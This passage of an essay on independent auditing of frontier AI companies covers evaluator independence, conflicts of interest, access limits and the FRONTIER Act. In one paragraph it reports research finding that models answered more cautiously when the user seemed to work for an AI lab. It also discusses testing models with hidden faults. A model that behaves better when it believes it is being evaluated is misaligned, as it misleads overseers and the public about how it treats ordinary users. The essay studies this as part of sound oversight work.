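On 18 September, more than 100 experts, including computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed a letter setting conditions for embedding evaluators. The first condition in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to have full editorial control and disclose possible conflicts of interest. No frontier AI company may own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make their payment depend on their findings.

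The letter also asks each company to embed several organisations and let them report where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff. Evaluators should disclose their methods, their findings and the terms of their access. According to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026), evaluators should also have the same access as the company's internal assessors, be able to reach the board, and be free to publish without retaliation.

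These conditions answer many of Chiodo's and Edwards's objections, but a company could meet the condition on payment and still decide whom to invite back. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, finds the same gap in the Forum's longer standard for independence. Bak-Coleman argues that the standard can't deal with an evaluator's hope of future access, and that its check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. An evaluator could be negotiating for a job at a company while assessing it.

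Bak-Coleman's earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, traces the ties between the Forum's 12 member organisations and the AI industry. The head of one member, for example, used to be OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser. Such ties don't show that anyone has softened a finding, and people who have worked at AI companies often know where to look for problems. But the worry about future access is well founded, because METR has said that concern about discouraging other developers affected how it negotiated redactions. Brundage and colleagues suggest a waiting period for people moving between AI companies and auditors in either direction, which would at least address the problem of job offers.

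#### Access against dependence

The benefits of giving auditors access are better documented than the harm from their becoming friends with the people they audit. In auditing experiments and at OpenAI, auditors found important things because they had data that outsiders lack. Nobody seems to have measured how much more lenient auditors become when they work inside an AI company. The evidence from Gujarat is only indirect, because auditors there depended on the factories for money and had little time to make friends, spending about three days a year at each one.

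Nuclear power offers a closer model. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at power plants, and Bak-Coleman notes that the plan for embedded AI evaluators borrows from this. But those inspectors work for the regulator, so even if they become friendly with the plant's staff, the plant can't remove them or decline to renew their contract. An embedded AI evaluator would risk both becoming friendly with the staff and losing access.

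It might help if one team worked inside the company to collect evidence and another team, which had never met the staff, judged it. This would take more people, and Chiodo already doubts there are enough, because an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team.

Embedded evaluators may also see better behavior from a model than its customers do. Researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, gave models the same tasks but changed who the user appeared to be. The models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work for an AI lab. The effect was small on average, but an evaluator with a staff account should also test the model as an ordinary customer.

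The first test of the promises came on 16 November, when OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements give them less than the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as a way of meeting its commitments under the White House accord, which are less demanding than Altman's promise.

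More access will help only if evaluators use it to test something definite. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state specific safety claims, which evaluators then try to confirm or refute in public. This would partly answer Cotra's complaint that developers don't make claims anyone can cleanly check. An evaluator could test "our monitoring covers every internal agent" much more easily than "the risk is low".

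### Why developers limit access

Developers have real reasons to limit what auditors see, and each has at least a partial answer.

**Trade secrets.** A rival could copy a design improvement from a page of notes, and one evaluator may work with several competing companies. The FRONTIER Act would let developers require auditors to read sensitive material on site, without copying it or taking notes. This would protect the secrets but make it harder for others to check the auditor's work. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, security testers and potential buyers under similar terms.

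A thief who copied a model's weights could run the model without the developer's safeguards, and nobody could get the copy back. But auditors rarely need their own copy, since they can run their analyses on the developer's computers or in a secure enclave.

*Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that Google and AVERI tried a version of this with Gemini. AVERI tested the model on prompts that Google was not allowed to see, while hardware attestation and approved redactions to the code kept Google's secrets from AVERI. The pilot shows that the method can work on a leading commercial model, not only on small open-weight ones, although its users still have to trust Google for part of it.

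Sharing transcripts with an auditor can compromise users' privacy, because transcripts can contain medical questions, passwords or business plans. A developer can remove personal details first, or have an AI model summarise the transcripts so that the auditor never reads them. But summaries lose information, and the models that read the Hugging Face transcripts made mistakes. Auditors could avoid much of the problem by focusing on agents that work inside the company and never deal with customers.

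Audits take computing power and engineers' time, and they can delay a release. The Hugging Face investigators used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models over their whole analysis. That is 0.004% of the $10 billion in AI spending that would put a developer in the FRONTIER Act's top tier, so the largest companies can't plausibly claim that this is too expensive. Smaller developers might not be able to afford it, which is a good reason to impose lighter duties on them.

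An outsider can't easily tell whether a company is withholding information for one of these reasons or to avoid embarrassment, so someone without a stake in the answer needs to be able to read what the company removed. Under the FRONTIER Act, federal and state law officers could challenge a redaction in a verifier's report, and a Commerce Department official could read the full version and decide.

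### Conditions for a believable audit

The evidence for the main conditions varies a great deal in strength.

| Condition | What supports it | Which arrangements meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer neither chooses nor directly pays the auditor | Experiment: Gujarat, as part of a package | None of the American ones |
| Someone repeats a random part of the auditor's work | Experiment: the same package | None, though the FRONTIER Act allows repeat assessments |
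| The auditor decides which records to examine | Case: OpenAI's first selection of transcripts was far from complete | The FRONTIER Act, if courts read "reasonably necessary" broadly |
| The auditor can study the model's internals and training | Experiments: this helps with some hidden faults, but often fails | The FRONTIER Act, under the same reading |
| A bad finding has consequences | Indirect evidence: Gujarat's dirtiest factories made the largest cuts | The FRONTIER Act |
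| The auditor can publish its findings and say what the company withheld | Mostly argument, with some support from METR's reviews | The September letter, as a request |
| Several auditors examine each company, with waiting periods between jobs | Argument | The September letter asks for several auditors |

The evidence is strongest for the first two conditions, although it comes from factories, and the American arrangements neglect these two most. The debate about embedding has focused on access, which matters a great deal, but an auditor with full access can still be reluctant to report its findings.

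Researchers could test this on AI auditors. They could give audit firms models with known hidden faults, as in AuditBench. They would tell half of the firms that the developer will decide whether to hire them again, and the other half that a third party assigns all future work. If the first group reported fewer of the faults it found, regulators would have evidence from AI auditing that who chooses the auditor affects what the auditor reports.
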